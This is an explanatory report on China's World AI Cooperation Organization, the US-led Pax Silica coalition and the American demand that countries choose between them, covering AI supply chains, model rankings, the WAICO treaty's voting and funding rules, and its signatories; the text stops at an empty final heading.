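# China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American demand that countries choose between AI coalitions

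## How two AI coalitions formed between 2025 and August 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body initiated by China and based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty, the WAICO Agreement, on 16 July 2026. Nine more had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica, whose participants want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both.

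The draft was undated, and the department had not sent it. Its purpose, according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, was to deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) listed those resources as chips, AI models and critical minerals. Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both coalitions. The influence of an American demand to choose depends a good deal on who makes these resources and who has to buy them.

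### What goes into AI, and who supplies it

Diplomats use "AI ecosystem" or "AI stack" to mean the whole chain of goods and skills that an AI service depends on. The chain starts with minerals such as gallium and rare earths, which go into chips, motors and power equipment. China has near-monopolies over some of the critical minerals and has used these to retaliate in the tariff war that President Trump began in 2025. Energy comes next, because a large data centre can draw as much electricity as a town. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where new data centres have become politically contentious. Countries with cheap power can therefore offer to host data centres. Kazakhstan is one of them, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

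The United States, however, has the advantage in chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best processors for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the most advanced production lines need machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Huawei offers China's strongest domestic alternative. In July 2026 it showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links chips to raise the computing power of large data centres, as described in bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*. Linking more chips can make up for weaker ones, but it uses more electricity.

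Data centres house thousands of these chips, which supply *compute*, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining 10%.

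Developers use compute to train models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which training adjusts until the system can write, program or reason. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable available at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify on suitable hardware. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and pay by use. The strongest American models are closed, while the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of theirs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The American industry has more money. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion and credited the country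 with 50 notable models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants, diagnostic tools and factory robots. No one has a commanding lead in applications. The same index ranks China first in robots, and American companies own most of the best-known consumer products.

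A country that makes none of this has to buy or borrow it, usually at several layers at once. For example, downloading an open-weight model costs nothing, but running a big one does. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has three trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at one byte per parameter, it would fill three terabytes of fast memory. That requires a rack or more of expensive chips, which the country would have to get from abroad.

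Each purchase also gives the seller some power over the buyer. El-Taher (2026) pointed out that countries relying on US-linked infrastructure may face American restrictions on advanced semiconductors and on dealings with Chinese companies. Huawei and other Chinese firms hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this gives the Chinese government leverage over how those countries deploy the technology, and critics allege that some of the equipment contains backdoors for espionage. Carnegie's analysts add that Chinese offers are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones, which largely explains why governments accept them anyway. Buyers could also lose access to some of China's leading models, as Reuters reported in August that the Chinese government was considering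 limits on foreign access to them.

The American government's main instrument is *export controls*, rules that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technologies abroad. They cover advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. Officials want to keep a lead in frontier models, which have military and economic uses that now include hacking without human help. Training these models takes enormous compute, and officials restrict advanced chips because they are the input China finds hardest to replace.

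In practice the policy lets more chips through than that logic suggests. In August 2025 the US government licensed Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell the H20 and MI308 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) argues that this deal put national security goals up for sale. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* offers a more favorable interpretation, in which sales of older chips help Nvidia pay for the next generation, so the United States can guard the newest designs and still stay about 18 months ahead of China. Chinese leaders object to the whole approach. In Shanghai in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries not to stretch the concept of national security in AI. He did not name the United States, but many listeners took the remark as a criticism of the controls.

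### From a proposal in Shanghai to a draft letter in Washington

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea of a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and suggested the city as its headquarters. Li called for "a widely accepted global governance framework for AI", Sixth Tone reported. At the same conference, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which emphasised training, technical exchange and common standards, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*.

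A few days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI Action Plan, which proposed to sell allies American chips, models and standards as one package while tightening export controls on adversaries. In August 2025, a hostile commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper with a stake in the dispute, correctly warned that the plan could force countries to choose sides.

Xi presented the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this was the first time China's top leader had put it to a multilateral leaders' meeting. Xi spoke of providing the world with "public goods on AI". The United States had skipped the leaders' part of the summit, so it did not respond to the proposal there.

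Six weeks later the State Department launched Pax Silica. On 12 December 2025 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg and representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the end of January (Hudson Institute, 2026). The United States recruited countries for what they could contribute. South Korea makes memory chips, Japan makes chipmaking materials and equipment, Australia has mines, and the Gulf states have energy and capital.

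The coalition grew most at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, brought the total to 24, by the count of Tanner and colleagues. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's accession, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. By mid-August the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The summit also produced a looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, in which the United States and 34 other countries backed a growth-oriented AI policy. Reuters described the draft letter as addressed to the statement's 35 signatories, but the United States is one of them, so there are presumably 34 recipients.

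On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO Agreement for China. Other signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day Xi presented the organisation as China's reply to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries outside the traditional Western alliances. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) highlights Guterres's description of it as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Signing does not bind a country that must still ratify the treaty, so the 38 countries that had signed by mid-August were not necessarily members.

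Pax Silica deals with supply chains, while WAICO deals with governance and access to AI, a contrast drawn in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributed their difference in tone to their starting positions, since China has to court third countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies. A government might reasonably want both a place in a chip supply chain and a vote on AI standards, and see no contradiction in signing both texts. The draft letter was an attempt to make the two commitments incompatible.

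### How far apart the best models are

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model described above, on the day of the Shanghai signing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere, in an interview in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The next day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its general index, at roughly a third of the cost per task. A government choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier that week would have seen a large difference in price for a small difference in quality.

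In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran a narrower test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with different results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their benchmarks, which tests whether a model can develop a complete working attack from a given software flaw. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

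The choice of test mattered even more in the autumn. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish its weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 and ranked fourth on the index that Artificial Analysis then used (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Franzen reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a harder one, which draws 60% of its weight from private test sets or held-out answers and puts more emphasis on long software and research tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new index and Kimi 46. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. The newer figure is probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

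The gap has since widened further, this time because of new American releases. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took second place behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). By 6 December, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model, at 47 and in twelfth place. Those figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay by the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) on why American models have pulled ahead again. The American lead had grown from 12 points to 18 in under six weeks. 祁 attributes it to American laboratories increasingly using their models to improve the next ones, on top of their advantage in compute.

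Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, as covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a gap of up to nine months. Ahmed blamed export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Even with a nine-month gap, a buyer of Chinese AI would get something close to the best model available nine months earlier. That is ample for a translation service or a tax office, but much less reassuring for anyone defending a power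 grid against attackers who have the newest models.

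## How WAICO decides, raises money and takes effect

The WAICO Agreement creates an organisation, lists its aims and leaves most of its work to later decisions. Signing the treaty does not give a country access to Chinese models or require it to buy any. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), but it is not a UN agency. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the treaty in August 2026. His main worry was that it needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

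### Purposes and functions

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal collectively with the risks of AI.

Article 3 lists WAICO's functions for serving these purposes. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members and to help them with *capacity-building*, which means training people and developing the institutions and equipment a country needs to use AI. It is also to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source software, promote global governance that converges with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations.

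The matching platform is the most commercial of these functions. For example, a health ministry might post its need for a diagnostic tool, and a company in another member country could offer to build one. China has far more AI to sell than any other signatory, so Chinese companies would probably provide much of the supply.

Risk is one of the four purposes, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models, collecting accident reports or inspecting developers. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, gives three work priorities in its summary *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: capacity-building, the matching platform and support for the UN. Their headings do not mention safety either. The Council could still take up safety testing as part of its work on standards if enough members wanted it.

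Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. The limit applies to the organisation, so a member can run any military AI programme without breaching it. The limit is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its own software can also help an intelligence service find them in other people's, and WAICO could presumably promote such a model for hospital use.

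WAICO's relationship with the UN is loose. When a reporter asked on 17 July how WAICO would relate to the UN's AI bodies, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework, according to Xinhua, but did not describe any formal link. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could gain influence at the UN by producing legally binding principles and guidelines, which it could do without another treaty. That seems optimistic, because coordinating standards and building consensus do not give WAICO the power to legislate, and a government that joined to get training for its engineers may not welcome binding rules.

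### The Council and its votes

Under Article 5, WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. All members can take part in the Council's annual plenary session, which elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. The treaty does not define the chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure. The Council can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC.

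The plenary meets once a year, so the Secretariat in Shanghai will presumably handle most of the work between meetings. The choice of its head and staff could therefore matter as much as many of the votes.

Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend for the Council to make decisions. Members first seek consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. If every effort to reach consensus fails, they can vote, and a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

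Turning this into numbers requires two assumptions. The first is that each member has one vote. Magliveras mentions no weighting by population or contributions, and Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, found that one vote per member state is the general practice. The second is that "present and voting" covers only members who vote yes or no, not those who abstain. The UN General Assembly's rules use this definition, but WAICO's Council could adopt a different one.

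The quorum is two-thirds of all members, rounded up. A proposal needs yes votes from two-thirds of the members voting yes or no, also rounded up. The table applies these rules to the three members needed to start WAICO, the 29 original signatories and the later total of 38.

| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Yes votes needed if only the quorum attends and half abstain | Yes votes needed if every member votes |
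|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures for the first two cases. With 29 members, he writes, any 13 votes will carry a decision, and with three members one vote can be enough. Neither is enough if the whole quorum votes, because 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one out of two is half. Magliveras probably rounded down, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3 and two-thirds of two is 1.3.

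Both numbers are possible if a member abstains. If 20 of the 29 members attend and one abstains, 19 votes remain and 13 of them are enough. If two of three members attend and one abstains, the other can pass a proposal alone. The second case would be strange in practice, because the Council votes only when it has failed to reach consensus, so somebody must have objected. In a meeting of two, the objector would have to block consensus and then abstain. If the objector votes no instead, the proposal needs at least two votes in favour, whatever the size of the organisation.

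Still, a small minority of members could make decisions for the whole organisation. If 38 countries joined, 26 attended and 13 of those abstained, nine could outvote the other four. Abstentions could be common on controversial proposals, because governments often abstain to avoid offending either side, and many of WAICO's signatories want good relations with both China and the United States.

China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 countries joined and voted, 13 of them could defeat a proposal. Thirteen could also prevent a meeting by staying away, since the remaining 25 would be one short of the quorum. China would need 12 partners to do either, and would probably find them more easily than any other member could, through trade, loans and the promise of technology.

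The first few members would have much more power. If China, Russia and one other country formed the initial Council, any two of them could outvote the third. They could also adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had a vote. Magliveras fears that such a small WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement. That arrangement might not last long, but countries that joined later would inherit its rules and need a two-thirds majority to change them if other members objected. A signatory that cares about those rules therefore has a reason to ratify early.

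### Who pays

The Council sets members' annual contributions under Article 9. It starts from each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

Each class corresponds to a number of units, and countries pay in proportion to their units. Suppose WAICO had 38 members and a budget of $12.3 million. If one member held 50 units, nine held five each and 28 held one each, the 123 units would cost $100,000 each. The largest contributor would pay $5 million, or about 41% of the budget, and the smallest contributors would each pay $100,000. These numbers are invented. The Agreement contains no budget, and the Council has yet to decide how closely to follow the postal scale.

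Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal union as a model. One possible reason is that nearly every country belongs to the union and has a contribution class in it, so the signatories could avoid a long negotiation over a new scale.

Article 9 also allows WAICO to receive contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, and to earn lawful revenue from cooperative projects. Magliveras takes the revenue provision to mean that WAICO could sell services to members and non-members. The Council must approve any outside contribution, and the contribution must not restrict or distort the organisation's purposes.

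These provisions would let a Chinese cloud company, for instance, help pay for the platform where it hopes to find customers. It is less clear whether the Chinese government could add a large voluntary gift to its annual contribution. Magliveras assumes that the "governments" in this list are those of non-members, but the word could also cover members. If it does, China could finance most of WAICO's work by itself, which would make membership cheap for poor countries and leave the organisation dependent on its host. The main safeguard is the Council's approval, which fewer than half the members can give when only the quorum attends.

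### Signing, ratifying, joining later and leaving

A government that signs a treaty approves the text and usually signals that it intends to join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies these rules, it need only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

Ratification is the step by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. Usually, a parliament or cabinet first approves the treaty at home, and the government then sends a formal document to the *depositary*, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and counts the ratifications. Normally, only this document counts towards entry into force. Some governments "accept" a treaty instead of ratifying it, which has the same effect internationally and often avoids a vote in parliament. A country that never signed the treaty can still become bound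 by it if it *accedes*.

Russia approved signing and accepting the WAICO Agreement in separate decisions. The government approved the signing in an order published on 17 July, according to *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The decision to accept the treaty came four months later.

Chinese officials call all 38 signatories "founding members", and SESEC listed 37 "member states" at the beginning of August. Legally, WAICO had no members then, because no signatory had ratified the treaty. The distinction affects voting, because the quorum and the majority both depend on how many countries have joined.

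Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve applications. Magliveras doubts that Western countries will be interested and thinks the organisers are mainly looking to Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America. He describes nothing in the treaty that would stop a member from also joining Pax Silica or any other coalition.

Leaving takes longer, because Article 17 requires a member to give at least a year's written notice. The member must also still pay what it already owes, including its annual contributions. Neither requirement applies to a signatory that has not ratified. It can leave the treaty unratified indefinitely or announce that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. Governments could therefore accommodate American pressure most easily before ratifying. A government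 could truthfully tell American diplomats that it is not a member of WAICO and Chinese diplomats that ratification is under review.

### Where the treaty stood in early December 2026

China was the first to ratify. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved the Agreement in a one-sentence decision. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the ratification showed China's commitment to establishing the organisation, according to Xinhua. Guo invited more countries to join.

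A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argued that cooperation on AI could not wait. It presented the speed of the decision to ratify, less than four months after the signing, as evidence that China backs its words with action. Ratification was the easy part for China, however, because the initiative was its own, the treaty gives Shanghai the headquarters, and the Standing Committee was unlikely to oppose it.

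Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the Agreement, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, as Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) also reports. China therefore appears to be the depositary, in which case Chinese officials will be responsible for announcing that the treaty has entered into force.

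China and Russia are the only countries known to have completed their domestic procedures, and Article 15 requires three. The treaty was therefore probably not in force in early December, although a third government may have accepted it without attracting much attention, especially if its cabinet could do so without a parliamentary debate. Fewer than two ratifications may also have counted by then. The Standing Committee's decision concerns China's domestic approval and does not mention the formal document, and the date on which Russia notified China is not public.

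WAICO needs only one more ratification to enter into force. It has dozens of signatories, and Belarus, Pakistan or Laos could ratify at any time. Entry into force is therefore a weak test of support. A much better one will be how many countries ratify in 2027, and whether they include large ones such as Brazil and Indonesia. Magliveras similarly warns that WAICO's future would be in doubt if the number of ratifications failed to rise well above three.

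A working secretariat also seems some way off. Lin said in July that China and the other founders would try to get the organisation running as soon as possible. In early August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC. In his November statement, Guo still referred to preparing to establish the body and turning it into a functioning entity. He named no head of the Secretariat, no budget and no opening date.

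Before the treaty enters into force, Chinese officials can prepare offices, recruit staff and hold training courses in WAICO's name. But unless the signatories agree to apply the treaty provisionally, the Council cannot yet take binding decisions and no country owes a contribution. The American draft letter of August was in effect a demand that countries stay out of WAICO, which did not yet legally exist.

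### Is WAICO an exercise in optics?

One criticism of WAICO at a Brookings Institution dialogue was that it is an exercise in optics without clear commitments. The treaty largely supports this criticism. The one concrete duty that Magliveras singles out is paying the annual contribution, and the amount has not yet been decided. Article 3 gives the organisation tasks but does not oblige China to train a given number of engineers, keep its models open or supply computing power. In July Xi promised training places to developing countries, but he did so in a speech, so no member could invoke the treaty if China did not provide them.

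Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, noted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about WAICO's funding or specific projects. For the moment, Blablová wrote, WAICO looked like "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". If so, a country that already receives Chinese training or equipment might gain little from joining, apart from a vote and a closer relationship with China.

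Defenders of WAICO can reply that critics are judging it as a regulator when its purpose is capacity-building. An organisation can run good courses without imposing rules on the people who attend. Guo described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Blablová, who is hardly a defender, also thinks it is a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body. She sees its appeal in the AI capabilities it might offer countries that lack them.

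This is a fair reply to anyone who expected WAICO to regulate AI, but the commitments are still missing. Training programmes need teachers, money and a timetable, and they are easier to measure than influence over norms. According to the India's World explainer *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, WAICO's importance depends partly on sustained funding. As far as is known, WAICO had published neither a budget nor a programme of its own by December, so there was nothing to measure yet.

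The criticism is also less damaging when WAICO is compared with Pax Silica. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding and creates no council in which its signatories can outvote the United States. WAICO's members would at least have a formal vote and a budget to debate. Countries that join Pax Silica mostly want the investments and chips that may follow, and WAICO's signatories may similarly be hoping for Chinese technology.

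An organisation with few commitments can still have influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gradually shape what governments regard as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He worries that WAICO will make state control of information look normal, though he considers China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. If so, a ministry that builds its services on Chinese software may adopt Chinese standards even if its government never ratifies the treaty.

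## Who signed the WAICO Agreement, and when

Thirty-seven of the 38 signatories are known by name. Twenty-nine signed at the ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more on 30 and 31 July. The table combines SESEC's list of countries with the dates in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | 16 July | 30 July | 31 July | Total |
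|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | – | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | – | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | – | 5 |
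| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | – | Georgia | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 1 | 7 | 37 |

SESEC puts Russia under Asia. The table instead follows a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which counts 12 Asian and ten African founders and names Russia separately. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet countries, lists the same six founders from that region in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Georgia signed two weeks later, bringing the total to seven of the 15 former Soviet republics.

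### The 38th signatory and the growth reported in August

It is unclear which country was the 38th to sign. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the total of 38 in a front-page article on 13 August, available in English as Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The country had therefore signed by that date, probably in the first two weeks of August. Neither the article nor Stanciuc's report of the South China Morning Post's count names the country. People's Daily also wrote that all 38 countries became founding members during the July conference, which is wrong, because only 29 had signed when the conference closed on 20 July.

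Most of the growth in WAICO reported in August had already happened in July, when at least eight of the nine additional countries signed, although Stanciuc described it as growing "at precisely the moment" that American officials were drafting their letter. The ninth country signed no later than the day before Reuters revealed the letter, so none of the known signatures can have been a response to that news. However, the draft is undated, so American diplomats may have been raising the subject privately while the last few governments were deciding.

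### What the signers' ranks show

Officials below the rank of head of state or government signed the WAICO Agreement on 16 July. The most prominent, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the presidential office, signed for Russia. The ministry does not give the ranks of most of the others. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, wrote that 29 heads of state and government signed the treaty on 17 July, which is wrong about both the date and the signers' rank.

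It lists all eight signers for the end of July. The ministers responsible for digital affairs signed for Brunei and Togo, and the ambassadors to China signed for Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan and Tanzania. Hoang Van Tuan signed for Vietnam as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the absence of an ambassador.

These differences do not matter legally. Under the Vienna Convention, a foreign minister can sign a treaty without special authorisation, while an ambassador or a chargé d'affaires normally needs a government document granting "full powers". Once the diplomat has that document, the signature has the same effect as a minister's.

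A signer's rank is some evidence of how much attention a government wanted to give the event, but the evidence is limited because many ministers were coming to Shanghai anyway for the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the ceremony. Brunei and Togo arguably made more of an effort by sending ministers two weeks later, unless those ministers had other business in China. Vietnam may have chosen its signer to keep the matter quiet, or its ambassador may have been away.

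A country that sent a senior signer has not necessarily chosen China's side. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI, three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Russia's signer had a less senior title, yet Russia was the second country to approve the treaty at home. Laos and Pakistan both sent deputy prime ministers but are not known to have approved it.

Attending the conference was an even weaker commitment. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. About 70 of those delegations did not sign, although some came from organisations that presumably could not. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, led a delegation to the opening, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *รอง นรม. และ รมว.กต. ได้ร่วมคณะผู้แทนไทย นำโดย นรม.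 ร่วมพิธีเปิดการประชุมปัญญาประดิษฐ์โลก ค.ศ. 2026* (2026). The ministry called the conference important because it would help WAICO produce concrete results, but Thailand is not among the 37 known signatories.

### How large the group is

The 38 signatories make up just under 20% of the UN's 193 member states. But SESEC reports that the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange calculated that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population.

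This is somewhat overstated. The countries have about 43% of the world's land outside Antarctica and 40% of its people, based on their areas and the UN's population estimates for 2025. China and Russia together account for almost half of each total.

| Country or group | Share of the world's land (without Antarctica) | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7% | 17% |
| Russia | 13% | 2% |
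| The other 35 known signatories | 23% | 21% |
| All 37 | 43% | 40% |

The 35 countries that signed alongside China and Russia have about 1.8 billion people, or a fifth of the world's population. More than half of them live in Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and Vietnam. Dominica has only about 70,000 people, but it would probably have the same vote in WAICO's Council as China.

Land area and population are also poor measures of a country's weight in AI. By the UN scientific panel's figures, China has more of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers than all countries other than the United States combined, and so more than all its WAICO partners combined. SESEC notes that most of the signatories have limited technological capabilities, and asks whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards.

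The figures support China's claim to have assembled a large group of developing countries. They are much weaker evidence that WAICO represents half the world, because China itself accounts for more than 40% of the population counted.

### African countries are well represented

African countries signed the WAICO Agreement at a higher rate than UN members as a whole, so a speaker at the Brookings Institution dialogue was mistaken in saying that few had taken part. Ten of the 29 founders on 16 July were African, or 34%, whereas African countries make up 28% of the UN's membership. Three of the eight countries that signed at the end of July were also African. By then, 24% of African states had signed, compared with 19% of all UN members.

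The remark is more defensible as a comparison between the number of signatories and China's influence in Africa. Hárs considers ten of the African Union's 55 members surprisingly low given that influence, and suggests that some governments are becoming more cautious about China. Three more African countries signed after Hárs wrote, but about three-quarters of the continent's countries still had not. Of the three most populous, Ethiopia is on the list, but Nigeria and Egypt are not.

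It is hard to tell from this evidence why a government stayed away. It may have distrusted the organisation or wanted to read the treaty first, or its officials may not have finished the paperwork in time. The text of the treaty was not yet public when Hárs wrote, two days after the ceremony.

### Who is absent

India is the most populous country that has not signed the WAICO Agreement. It has about 18% of the world's people, so its signature would raise the signatories' share of world population from 40% to about 58%. The other four countries that gave BRICS its name, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, all signed on the first day. Eco-Business lists India among the members of Pax Silica, along with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, which have not signed the agreement either.

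Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain did not sign, and the Emirates and Qatar had both joined Pax Silica by January. Their absence hurts WAICO because they could have helped China pay for training and computing power. The two signatories with the highest incomes per head, Brunei and Oman, are too small to contribute much.

No EU member state has signed, and neither have the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand. Magliveras (2026) attributes the EU's lack of interest to the binding rules already in its AI Act. Serbia and Georgia, which have both applied to join the EU, have signed.

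China did better in nearby regions. All the Central Asian countries except Turkmenistan signed on the first day. In Southeast Asia, the signatures of Brunei and Vietnam brought the total to seven of the 11 members of ASEAN, the regional association. Thailand, Singapore, the Philippines and Timor-Leste have not signed.

The unidentified 38th signatory could be one of the absent countries. It is unlikely to be India or an EU state, because their signature would have been major news. A smaller country that signed through its embassy, as Dominica did, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

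### The count since August

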